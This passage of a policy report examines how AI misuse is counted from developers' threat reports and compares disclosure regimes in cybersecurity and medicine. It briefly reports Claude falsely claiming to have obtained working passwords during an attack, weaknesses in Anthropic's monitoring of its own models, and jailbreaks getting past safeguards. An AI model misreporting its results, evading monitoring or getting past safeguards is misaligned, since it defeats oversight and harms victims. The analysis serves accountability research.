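A bias that stays the same from year to year doesn't distort a trend. If a database always records one fraud in 100, a doubling in the database means a doubling in reality. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than totals. Their argument works when a source's methods stay the same, but developers have changed theirs. Anthropic has retuned its classifiers towards the highest-risk users, and OpenAI has begun to count its referrals and promised a safety report every six months. Each of these changes could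 make reported misuse rise or fall even if actual misuse stayed the same.

Ordinary uncertainty alone can obscure a trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimated chatbots' harmful replies about suicide, assuming that their figures could be wrong by a factor of about two for harm and about 1.5 for use. They then repeated the comparison many times with random values that reflected this uncertainty. Use grew while harm per conversation fell in 58.6 percent of the results, both grew in 9.8 percent, and the remaining 31.6 percent gave no clear answer. Fraud is harder to judge because fraudsters don't report how many people they try to deceive. Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by comparing it with a broad population instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, which they call a weak denominator.

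The worst cases are the most likely to become public, but a rise in their severity does not by itself show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the upper limit of harm from AI appears to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. However, the worst case on record also tends to get worse as incidents accumulate. If one incident in 10,000 ends in a death, the chance of at least one death is about 10 percent among 1,000 incidents and 95 percent among 30,000. More serious cases could therefore come from growing use, even if the typical incident is no more dangerous than before. The public still has more deaths to worry about, but a regulator who wants to know whether the systems are becoming more dangerous would need the number of incidents as well as the severity of the worst one.

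### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. The same method can estimate how many misuse cases are missing from two lists.

Suppose that one list contains 40 cases and another contains 30, and that six cases appear on both. A fifth of the second list is also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all misuse, the first list must contain about a fifth of all misuse too, which makes the total 200:

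40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists together name 64 different cases, which leaves an estimated 136 on neither. The estimate is rough because so few cases appear on both lists. Four matches would have implied 300 cases in total, and nine would have implied 133.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Suppose the editors of the second list read the first and copy ten cases that they would otherwise have missed. The second list now has 40 cases, 16 of which are also on the first. The estimate falls to 100, half of the true total, even though the second list is more complete than before.

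Lists can depend on each other even if their editors never communicate. Suppose that 50 of the 200 cases are spectacular and 150 are dull. The first list includes 30 spectacular cases and ten dull ones, and the second includes 20 spectacular cases and ten dull ones. About 13 cases will appear on both lists, nearly all of them spectacular, and the formula will give a total of about 95. If the lists specialise in different things, such as espionage and fraud, they will have few cases in common and the estimated total will be too high.

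All of these problems affect estimates of AI misuse. The OECD's incident monitor picks up news about developers' reports, OpenAI and Anthropic share leads, and journalists and developers both prefer cases that are new or severe. Estimates based on any two of these sources would probably be too low. Developers' reports and the FBI's fraud complaints are more independent of each other, but they cover such different kinds of misuse that an estimate based on them could easily be too high.

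Removing identifying details protects people, but it also makes unpublished cases harder to count, because the analyst has to recognise when two entries describe the same case. A developer may leave out the victim's name, the date and the sum lost, while the victim's complaint does not mention AI. If the analyst missed two of the six matches for this reason, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

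### Whether withheld evidence is different

Selection matters only if hidden cases differ from visible ones. Anthropic's publications give some indication that they do. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it described. In its much less selective study of 832 banned accounts, only 6.5 percent of the accounts had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. The two sources measure different things and cover different months, so better models may explain part of the gap. Still, one would expect such a gap if Anthropic writes up its most advanced cases.

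Better evidence comes from people who have read both what a company published and what it withheld. The evaluator METR has done this with Anthropic's *Risk Report*, although its review covered misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) rather than misuse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

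They still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards. A reader of the public version might have reached the same conclusion about the risk but been too confident about the monitoring, which will matter more as the models improve.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding the details. The public *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring does not reach all use of AI agents and can be disabled in simple ways. A full description of those weaknesses could end up in search engines and in the training data of future models. The review is evidence that well-justified omissions can change an expert's judgement. It does not show that Anthropic is bad at catching customers who misuse Claude, because the monitoring covers Anthropic's models working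 inside the company.

The public version of the same *Risk Report* also said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

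METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't properly check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

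Withheld evidence does not always change a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Withheld evidence can also favour a company. Few people outside the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could have known how often ChatGPT, by OpenAI's account, had refused the shooter's requests until OpenAI's court filing became public.

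Developers can also filter the reviews before publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. But if a company had vetoed a different review, the public might never have known it existed. These examples are too few, and too loosely related to misuse, to show how many misuse cases a developer hides or how serious they are. A similar reviewer could find out by comparing a developer's closed misuse cases with its published ones.

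### New abilities or only speed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Less than two weeks later, the US House Committee on Homeland Security cited the report in letters asking Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, published by the privacy association IAPP, reports that members focused on Anthropic's findings at the December 17 hearing.

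One company's account of one case helped set the agenda for a congressional hearing. It also added to a dispute about whether AI gives attackers new abilities or only lets them do familiar things faster. If AI only adds speed, defenders may mostly need to fix known weaknesses sooner, but if it also adds abilities, they may have to worry about people who were never dangerous before.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the attackers it saw were using AI to speed up their existing methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The Chinese operation that Anthropic reported fits that description in one respect, since the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, according to Anthropic. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

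In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that AI has given attackers new abilities. It describes a political activist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom kept up attacks on multiple victims. Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. It also says the methods of the Chinese operation have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

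The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A lone activist who can suddenly do the work of a skilled team has gained an ability, even if every technique has been in use for years. Anthropic measures the advantage AI gives an attacker by speed, scale and depth, and it considers AI's help at every stage of an attack a more pronounced danger than the discovery of new software flaws. On that account, enough added speed can give an attacker a new ability. To measure this, investigators would need to know what each attacker could do without AI, which they can only partly learn from an account's prompts.

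One reliable case is enough to show that AI can give someone a new ability, even if thousands of cases of ordinary speed-up go unpublished. Missing cases are a much bigger problem for the claim that attackers gain no new abilities, because a single hidden case could disprove it. OpenAI's statement could cover only the users it had caught, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to have escaped detection.

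The bias probably runs the other way for estimates of how often AI provides new abilities. Suppose five cases in 1,000 involve a new ability, and developers publish 40 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. New abilities would then appear in about 17 percent of published cases but only 0.5 percent of all cases. Anthropic says it chooses cases for their novelty, so its reports almost certainly exaggerate this share. Attackers who hide well would reduce the exaggeration, but nobody knows by how much.

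Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In December 2026, two OpenAI models compromised the AI Security Institute's hardest test network without human help. Some conditions made the test easier, but the claim that models can only speed up attacks is now hard to defend. The test does not show how many attackers use models this way.

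### Hosted models or downloaded ones

Most published cases involve hosted models, which run on a company's servers. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot see how it is used. Politicians disagree about whether that makes open release too dangerous. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models because they help researchers and small businesses and spread American technology abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support, warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily and that its developer cannot recall it. The report's evidence that attackers use AI comes partly from AI companies' own security analyses.

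The cases that developers publish cannot show whether people misuse hosted or downloaded models more. A developer has practically no chance of finding and reporting misuse of a model that runs on a user's own computer. If developers published 50 cases from hosted models and none from downloaded ones, the actual number of downloaded-model cases could be ten or 10,000. Reweighting fails in this situation, and more detailed reports about hosted models would not help.

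Criminals have plausible reasons to prefer either hosted or downloaded models. Hosted models are usually more capable and need no special hardware, and attackers evidently value them, since they steal API keys and return after bans. With a downloaded model, nobody can ban the user, the developer has no logs for the police to request, and the user can remove the safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, has reported that offenders use openly available image generators offline for this reason.

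Official tests provide some evidence, but they measure only how readily a model complies with malicious requests, not how often criminals make them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested openly released models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

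Misuse of a hosted model is sometimes used in arguments about open models. In April 2025 a House committee's report on DeepSeek quoted an account from OpenAI, a DeepSeek competitor, of how DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards on OpenAI's models to extract the models' reasoning. If this happened as OpenAI described, the misuse took place on OpenAI's servers. It is a reasonable criticism of DeepSeek, but it provides no evidence of how people misuse DeepSeek's models.

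The published cases make hosted models look like a larger problem than downloadable ones, so the bias in developers' reports favours the argument for open release. The same bias could also make developers' safeguards look more effective than they are. If a fraudster is banned from ChatGPT and continues with a downloaded model, OpenAI records one fewer fraudster even though the contractors still receive the same letters.

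Evidence from victims' computers is less one-sided. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Qwen, an openly released model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it received. The team found this without Alibaba's help. The two categories overlap in this case, because the attackers used a copy of Qwen on another company's servers, and that company could in principle have kept records. Police could collect more such evidence by noting which models they find on the computers of everyone they arrest for online fraud. Their sample would overrepresent careless criminals, but it would not depend on whether a developer was monitoring use.

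### Foreign states or ordinary fraud

The House hearing in December 2025 treated AI misuse largely as a foreign threat. "This is about national security," said Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, according to IAPP. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which two House members had introduced the month before, focuses instead on fraud and would raise the penalties for committing it with AI.

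The House committee had Anthropic's account of Chinese espionage, and lawmakers who care more about fraud can cite the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI. Each side has an official source that supports it, but neither source contains a representative mix of cases.

Anthropic's September report includes ten surveillance cases and one fraud case. Fraud would still be the more common misuse of Claude if a surveillance case were more than ten times as likely as a fraud to appear in the report. A ratio well above ten is easy to believe, since Anthropic apparently included the one fraud because of its size. Developers' reports therefore almost certainly overstate the share of misuse that comes from states, while the FBI's data understate it.

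But priority depends on harm as well as numbers. In the invented example at the start, frauds outnumbered state-linked operations 45 to 1, so the two types would do equal total harm if the average operation did 45 times as much harm as the average fraud. Some operations surely do more than that. A stolen design for a military drone may get people killed, and a dissident whom the police identify may go to prison, while a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment.

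Correcting the number of frauds for underreporting, but not the average loss, could make the comparison worse. In the example, multiplying the true number of frauds by the average loss in published cases would exaggerate the harm from fraud almost 20-fold, and it could make state-linked operations look less important than they are. A fair comparison needs typical losses. Complaint records are a better source for these than threat reports, although people who lose small sums often don't complain.

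The right priority also depends on who is setting it. Banks, police and victims can discover a fraud, but a developer may be the only outsider able to discover that a security bureau has Claude write daily briefings on exiles. So Anthropic's investigators may be right to spend more time on state actors than the number of cases alone would justify. Congress also has to make decisions about banks and police, so Anthropic's choice of cases is a poor guide to how Congress should divide money.

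## Disclosure arrangements in cybersecurity

Companies that suffer computer break-ins have most of the same reasons to stay silent as AI developers. They owe their customers confidentiality, they expect lawsuits, and a careless announcement can help the next attacker. Over about thirty years, researchers, industry groups and governments have still found several ways to share some of the information. In most of them, others receive the information before the public does, and sometimes the public never receives it.

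### Secrecy with a deadline

Publishing a flaw in a program teaches attackers how to use it, but if the finder tells only the program's maker, the maker may ignore it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication. The maker can then write a fix (a patch) before attackers learn of the flaw, but can't suppress the report.

The deadlines for disclosing software flaws are mostly a matter of custom. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the patch arrives in time, the team usually holds back technical details for another 30 days so that people can install it.

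The public then gets an entry in CVE, a catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. An entry on that list means somebody has suffered an attack, but it doesn't identify the victims or give their number.

Disclosure does seem to make software makers release patches faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that it made a maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the vulnerabilities it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Project Zero's figures are weaker evidence because the team chooses which products to examine and makers may have sped up for other reasons.

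The CVE catalogue has gaps too. Many software makers assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so a flaw they patch quietly may not be listed. MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, depends on US government funding, and in April 2025 its contract was within a day of running out when CISA extended it. The EU opened its own catalogue a month later.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that could be a useful model for disclosing AI misuse. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself. Outsiders can therefore count the reported flaws whose details are still secret.

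### Protection for companies that share

A company that detects an attack could warn others the same day, but its lawyers may worry that the warning will break a privacy law, draw a regulator's attention or help someone sue the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that worry by letting American companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An indicator might be an attacker's network address or a description of how the attacker got past a security control.

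An AI developer sharing this kind of information would not have to know whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. It would still have to protect classified information, and the 2015 act does not affect the GDPR. Before sharing, a company must remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows identifies a particular person. For example, it can share the address a hacker sends phishing emails from, but it normally has to remove the names of the employees who received them.

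Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's main protections: an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, limits on liability, and a guarantee that sharing does not waive legal privilege. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the act also limits how regulators may use what they receive.

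But much AI misuse falls outside the act, which protects warnings about threats to computer systems and expressly excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. A warning about the Russian group that stole data from ministries would clearly qualify. A warning about the invoice fraudster probably wouldn't, because his letters deceive people without breaking into a computer. A warning about a police bureau that has a chatbot write briefings on dissidents probably wouldn't qualify either.

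The protection has also become unreliable. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November for about two months. In February 2026, Congress extended it to the end of September, with retroactive effect (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

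The House version of the annual defence bill, unlike the Senate version, would renew the act for ten years. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts CISA, whose past practices he regards as a threat to free speech.

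A retroactive renewal protects companies that shared information during a lapse, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. During the first lapse, officials and executives told Cybersecurity Dive that the government might be receiving less information, which was a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

Even with the protection in force, companies have received far more than they have sent. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government contributed indicators to the government's automated exchange. The inspector general of CISA's parent department found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor stopped sharing. The law did not change in those years, so fear of lawsuits cannot explain the fall. A company that shares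 an indicator has to do the work of preparing it, while the benefit goes to everyone else.

Security teams control how far recipients may share a warning with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Information marked red stays with the individuals who received it. Amber may go to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the sender adds "strict". Green may circulate within the security community, and clear may go to anyone. No law enforces the labels, but a person who ignores them will soon stop receiving warnings.

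The labels have no built-in expiry date. A warning marked amber in 2024 stays amber until the sender changes it, and few senders have a reason to review old warnings. A developer could instead mark a fraud case amber for 90 days and clear after that, which would apply the deadline used for software flaws to private sharing.

### Compulsory reports that stay confidential

The 2015 act does not require anyone to report an attack. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 partly to fill that gap, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. CIRCIA will require companies in sectors such as energy and health to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

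The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) makes it less risky for companies to report cyber incidents honestly. It exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests and generally bars regulators from using them to punish the companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will publish quarterly summaries of the reports with the names removed.

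Companies do not have to do any of this yet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, a year after it was legally due, and was still pending in November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, but other organisations can report voluntarily and may get protection from disclosure.

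Industry had objected that CISA's draft incident reporting rule covered too many companies, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, and demanded sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. The national cyber director has since promised that the final rule will fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that under these requirements, a utility can already owe reports on the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

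The EU has moved faster. Its NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report about a month later. The authority can inform the public if people need to know. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not finished adopting theirs.

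The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and it applies in member states without national laws to implement it. Its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties from December 2027. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Security experts opposed that duty while the law was under negotiation, because it gives governments a list of unpatched flaws that spies would want. Hackers also target the agencies that hold such lists, and broke into two of CISA's systems in early 2024. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts how companies should report attacks on AI agents. The experts also raised concerns about leaks and attacks on the reporting system.

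The best evidence of how much goes unreported without such a duty comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang. The FBI had secret access to the gang's network for seven months from July 2022, so it could see whom the gang was attacking. Only about 20 percent of the victims had gone to the police. Investigators rarely have such a good count of all the victims. An AI developer's logs could provide a similar count, since they may show an attacker targeting victims who never report the attack to anyone.

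The effect of a duty to report is less clear. Vague wording may lead companies that fear penalties to report everything and companies that doubt their legal protection to report nothing. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, expect both problems if the law does not clearly define which AI capabilities must be reported. The nearest evidence on results comes from American state laws that require companies to notify people whose data they have lost. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. But under those laws companies notify the victims, who can cancel a bank card, whereas under CIRCIA they report to an agency.

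### What companies must tell investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks publicly since December 2023. A company must do so within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response if published.

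This rule overrides a commercial motive, managers' wish not to frighten investors, more than a duty of confidentiality. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied attacks from before the rule. When an attack that a company had withheld was discovered, its shares fell about 3.6 percent in the month of discovery, compared with 0.7 percent for attacks that companies had disclosed themselves. They concluded that managers were withholding the more severe attacks.

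AI developers' threat reports have the opposite bias, towards spectacular cases, probably because disclosing a cyberattack embarrasses the company that was attacked, while a threat report usually shows a developer catching somebody else.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, normally for 30 days at a time. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12. Its filing gave the dates of both delays, so readers knew why the disclosure was three months late. AI developers seldom give this kind of explanation in their threat reports.

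Many filings are of limited use. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* reports that 54 companies made 80 filings about cyber incidents between December 2023 and early 2025, but only 26 of the filings used the heading for material incidents. Companies can use another heading for an attack that they consider minor or have not yet assessed, and a senior SEC official encouraged this in May 2024. Counting only filings under the material heading will therefore miss attacks that later prove serious, while counting every filing will include trivial attacks and updates.

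Companies have also concealed real attacks by warning only of general risks. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies, under its older rules, for playing down break-ins linked to the 2020 hack of the software firm SolarWinds. One of them, Unisys, had described such risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. In November 2023, a month before the SEC's newer disclosure rule took effect, a ransomware gang tried to use it against its own victim by reporting the company to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

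Financial trade groups argue that the rule produces premature disclosures that are less informative to investors and expose companies to class actions. According to LexBlog, they say material incidents would still become public under other rules. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) also asks the SEC to withdraw Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks.

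The rule is still in force, but lawyers expect less aggressive enforcement under the SEC's current chair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC*. The SEC's November 2026 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would change the disclosure rules on executives' pay but not Item 106.

### Pooled cases without names

Some organisations will share details of an attack only if nobody can trace the details back to them. Verizon, a telecoms company, collects cases from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others for its yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*, and asks these contributors to leave out anything that identifies a person or an organisation. The cases follow a common format called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, which systems or people they targeted, and how the attack affected those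 targets. Anthropic became a contributor in 2026.

No law requires organizations to contribute data to Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, and the arrangement does not depend on a law that must be renewed. The 2025 report covers 22,052 incidents, including 12,195 confirmed data breaches, and is free to read. It breaks down patterns by industry and region, such as how often attackers begin with a stolen password. Security teams use the report widely, but there is little evidence on whether it prevents breaches.

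Verizon acknowledges that its cases are not a representative sample. Contributors send what they have, and one new insurer with many small customers could shift the figures.

An AI developer's records fit VERIS awkwardly because the format describes incidents, which normally have a victim, and the developer sees attackers who may not have a victim yet. Many of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse were used to build tools, with no victim that Anthropic could identify.

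When an AI-assisted attack has a victim, the AI developer may hold the attacker's prompts while a forensic firm holds the evidence from the victim's computers. Once both have removed the names from their records, Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report may count one attack twice, and nobody will learn that the attacker used an AI model. A trusted intermediary could match the two records before deleting the identifying details.

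### One breach, six dates

Suppose that by 2027 Congress has renewed the 2015 act and the CIRCIA rule is in force. An attacker uses a hosted AI model to find an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program, then exploits the flaw to steal customer records from a New York-listed gas company with a Belgian subsidiary.

The company discovers the theft on Friday, March 5, and tells the program's maker the same day. On Monday, March 15, the company decides that the theft is material.

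| Date | Disclosure | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | First warnings, from the subsidiary under NIS2 and from the program's maker under the Cyber Resilience Act | National authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Nothing |
| March 7 | The attacker's network addresses, marked amber, under the 2015 act | Other gas companies | Nothing |
| March 8 | The gas company's CIRCIA report | CISA | A share of an anonymous quarterly summary, months later |
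| March 12 | The patch and a CVE entry | Everyone | The flaw, the fix, and perhaps that attackers have used it |
| March 19 | The SEC filing | Everyone | The company's name and the date and rough scale of the theft |
| Spring 2028 | Verizon's report, if a contributor sent the case in | Everyone | One unnamed case among thousands |

The last date is so late because Verizon's counting year runs from November to October and the report appears the following spring.

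By March 19 the public can read one document about the flaw and another about the attack on the gas company, but has to guess that they are connected. Neither mentions AI, because the gas company and the program's maker don't know that the attacker used it. The AI developer has the attacker's prompts, which may name the gas company and describe the flaw.

But the compulsory rules in the table do not require the developer to report anything, because it did not make the flawed program and a customer who misuses its model has not attacked its systems. It could still use the three voluntary arrangements. If it noticed the attack early enough, it could report the flaw to the program's maker before the theft. It could also send indicators to the gas industry or to other developers in the Frontier Model Forum, and add the case to Verizon's pool. Only adding the case to Verizon's pool would be likely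 to tell the public that AI was involved.

Mascellino reports that CISA's revised form, released in November 2026, describes attackers' behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts. If CISA published its totals by technique, it would be easier to compare them with Anthropic's. If a technique was common among the banned accounts but rare in victims' reports, attackers might be asking about it more than using it, or victims might be failing to notice it.

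### A ban is not a patch

Coordinated disclosure works because a patch changes the effect of publication. Before a patch is available, the details mainly help attackers, but afterwards they give users a reason to install it. Banning a fraudster from an AI service does much less to make publication safe, because he can open another account or download a model, and the letter that fooled one contractor can fool others. Advice on building a weapon stays dangerous however long a developer waits to publish it, and the names in a transcript are still personal data after 90 days.

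Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent in AI misuse to software flaws, because a developer can block one before describing it. But a variation may still work on the developer's next model or on a competitor's.

AI misuse also harms different people than an ordinary security attack does. In an ordinary attack, someone exploits a weakness in a system and harms the organisation that runs it, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. When someone misuses a chatbot, the developer runs the system and the harm falls on an outsider, such as a contractor who pays a false invoice. A law that requires victims to report will therefore not cover the developer, which has the best evidence but has suffered no loss that would prompt it to call an insurer or the police.

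O'Brien and colleagues have adapted coordinated disclosure to a problem that a patch may not solve. They propose that developers and researchers who discover a dangerous ability in a model report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies and companies that could prepare, for instance by securing infrastructure the model could attack. Keeping the report confidential would give defenders time to act before the public learned of the ability. The proposal concerns what models can do, but the same reasoning applies to some misuse. A developer could warn banks about a new kind of invoice fraud, give them a few weeks to adjust their checks, and then publish the method.

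Some reasons for keeping a misuse case secret are temporary. Police close investigations, companies replace stolen API keys, and attackers abandon their network addresses. A deadline would suit these cases, and Project Zero's trial suggests how to keep track of them. Within a week of closing a case, a developer could publish the type of misuse, the month the case closed, and the date by which it would describe the case or explain why it would not. If an entry read "Invoice fraud, closed in May, account due by August" and no account appeared by then, anyone could see that the developer had missed its deadline and ask why.

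## Adverse-event reporting for medicines

A researcher can describe a software flaw without mentioning the software's users, but the evidence that a medicine is dangerous comes from patients' medical histories, which doctors have to keep confidential. Medicine regulators nevertheless collect millions of case reports a year and publish part of each one. Several countries set up reporting systems in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964.

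The reports describe adverse events, meaning harm to someone using a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The American definition includes deliberate overdoses and drug abuse, so the system covers some misuse as well as side effects.

### One report, from the doctor to the public

Suppose a patient's liver fails three weeks after he starts taking a new painkiller. US law doesn't require his doctor to report this, but the health privacy law, HIPAA, allows it. According to the FDA, the country's drug regulator, doctors and hospitals can report adverse events to the agency or the manufacturer without the patient's permission, though they must make a reasonable effort to send only the information the report needs. The Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for an AI developer that wants to report misuse to a safety agency only when somebody's life or health is in immediate danger.

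The doctor calls the manufacturer, which does have a duty to report. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, gives the company 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about an event that is serious and unexpected. Death, a hospital stay and lasting disability count as serious, and an event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. The company reports other adverse events quarterly for the first three years after the drug's approval and then once a year.

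The company must report an adverse event even if it does not yet know whether the painkiller caused it. Under the rule, though, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug did any harm. The company must keep its records of adverse events for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval if the company fails to keep them or to report. An AI developer, by contrast, may promise a customer not to keep any conversations.

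The report gives the patient's age, sex, weight and medical history, the dose and dates of treatment, any other medicines he took, the lot number, test results, and a short narrative of what happened. It also records whether the problem went away when he stopped taking the drug and came back when he started again, which is some of the best evidence a single case can offer that the drug caused the problem. The company replaces his name with a code but gives the FDA the doctor's name, so that someone can call her with questions.

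eCFR's *§ 20.63 Personnel, medical, and similar files* forbids both the FDA and the manufacturer to identify the patient or anyone who voluntarily reports an adverse event "in response to a request, demand, or order". There are narrow exceptions, for example if both people consent in writing or if a court orders disclosure in a malpractice case between them. The rule overrides any state law that would require more disclosure. *Say What You Mean*, a law review note about medical devices, explains the worry behind such protections: people will report less if their reports turn up in lawsuits. The same rule says that the FDA will not delete a business or product name on privacy grounds, so the public can still learn which drug the patient took.

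For years the FDA published these reports every quarter through a database, FAERS. It switched to daily updates in August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025). In March 2026 it replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS also covers vaccines and cosmetics, and was due to add medical devices and food by the end of May. The FDA had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch didn't change what companies have to submit.

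Reports published faster can still be incomplete. According to RAPS's *FDA launches searchable adverse event database*, the FDA's first searchable dashboard left out the narratives when it opened in 2017, and anyone who wanted one had to file a freedom-of-information request.

### Different readers, different amounts of detail

If the man lived in Belgium, his case would go into EudraVigilance, the EU's database. Companies there have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days for others. Patients can report too, and EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) encourages them to do so even if they aren't sure that the medicine was responsible. (The EMA is the EU's medicines agency.)

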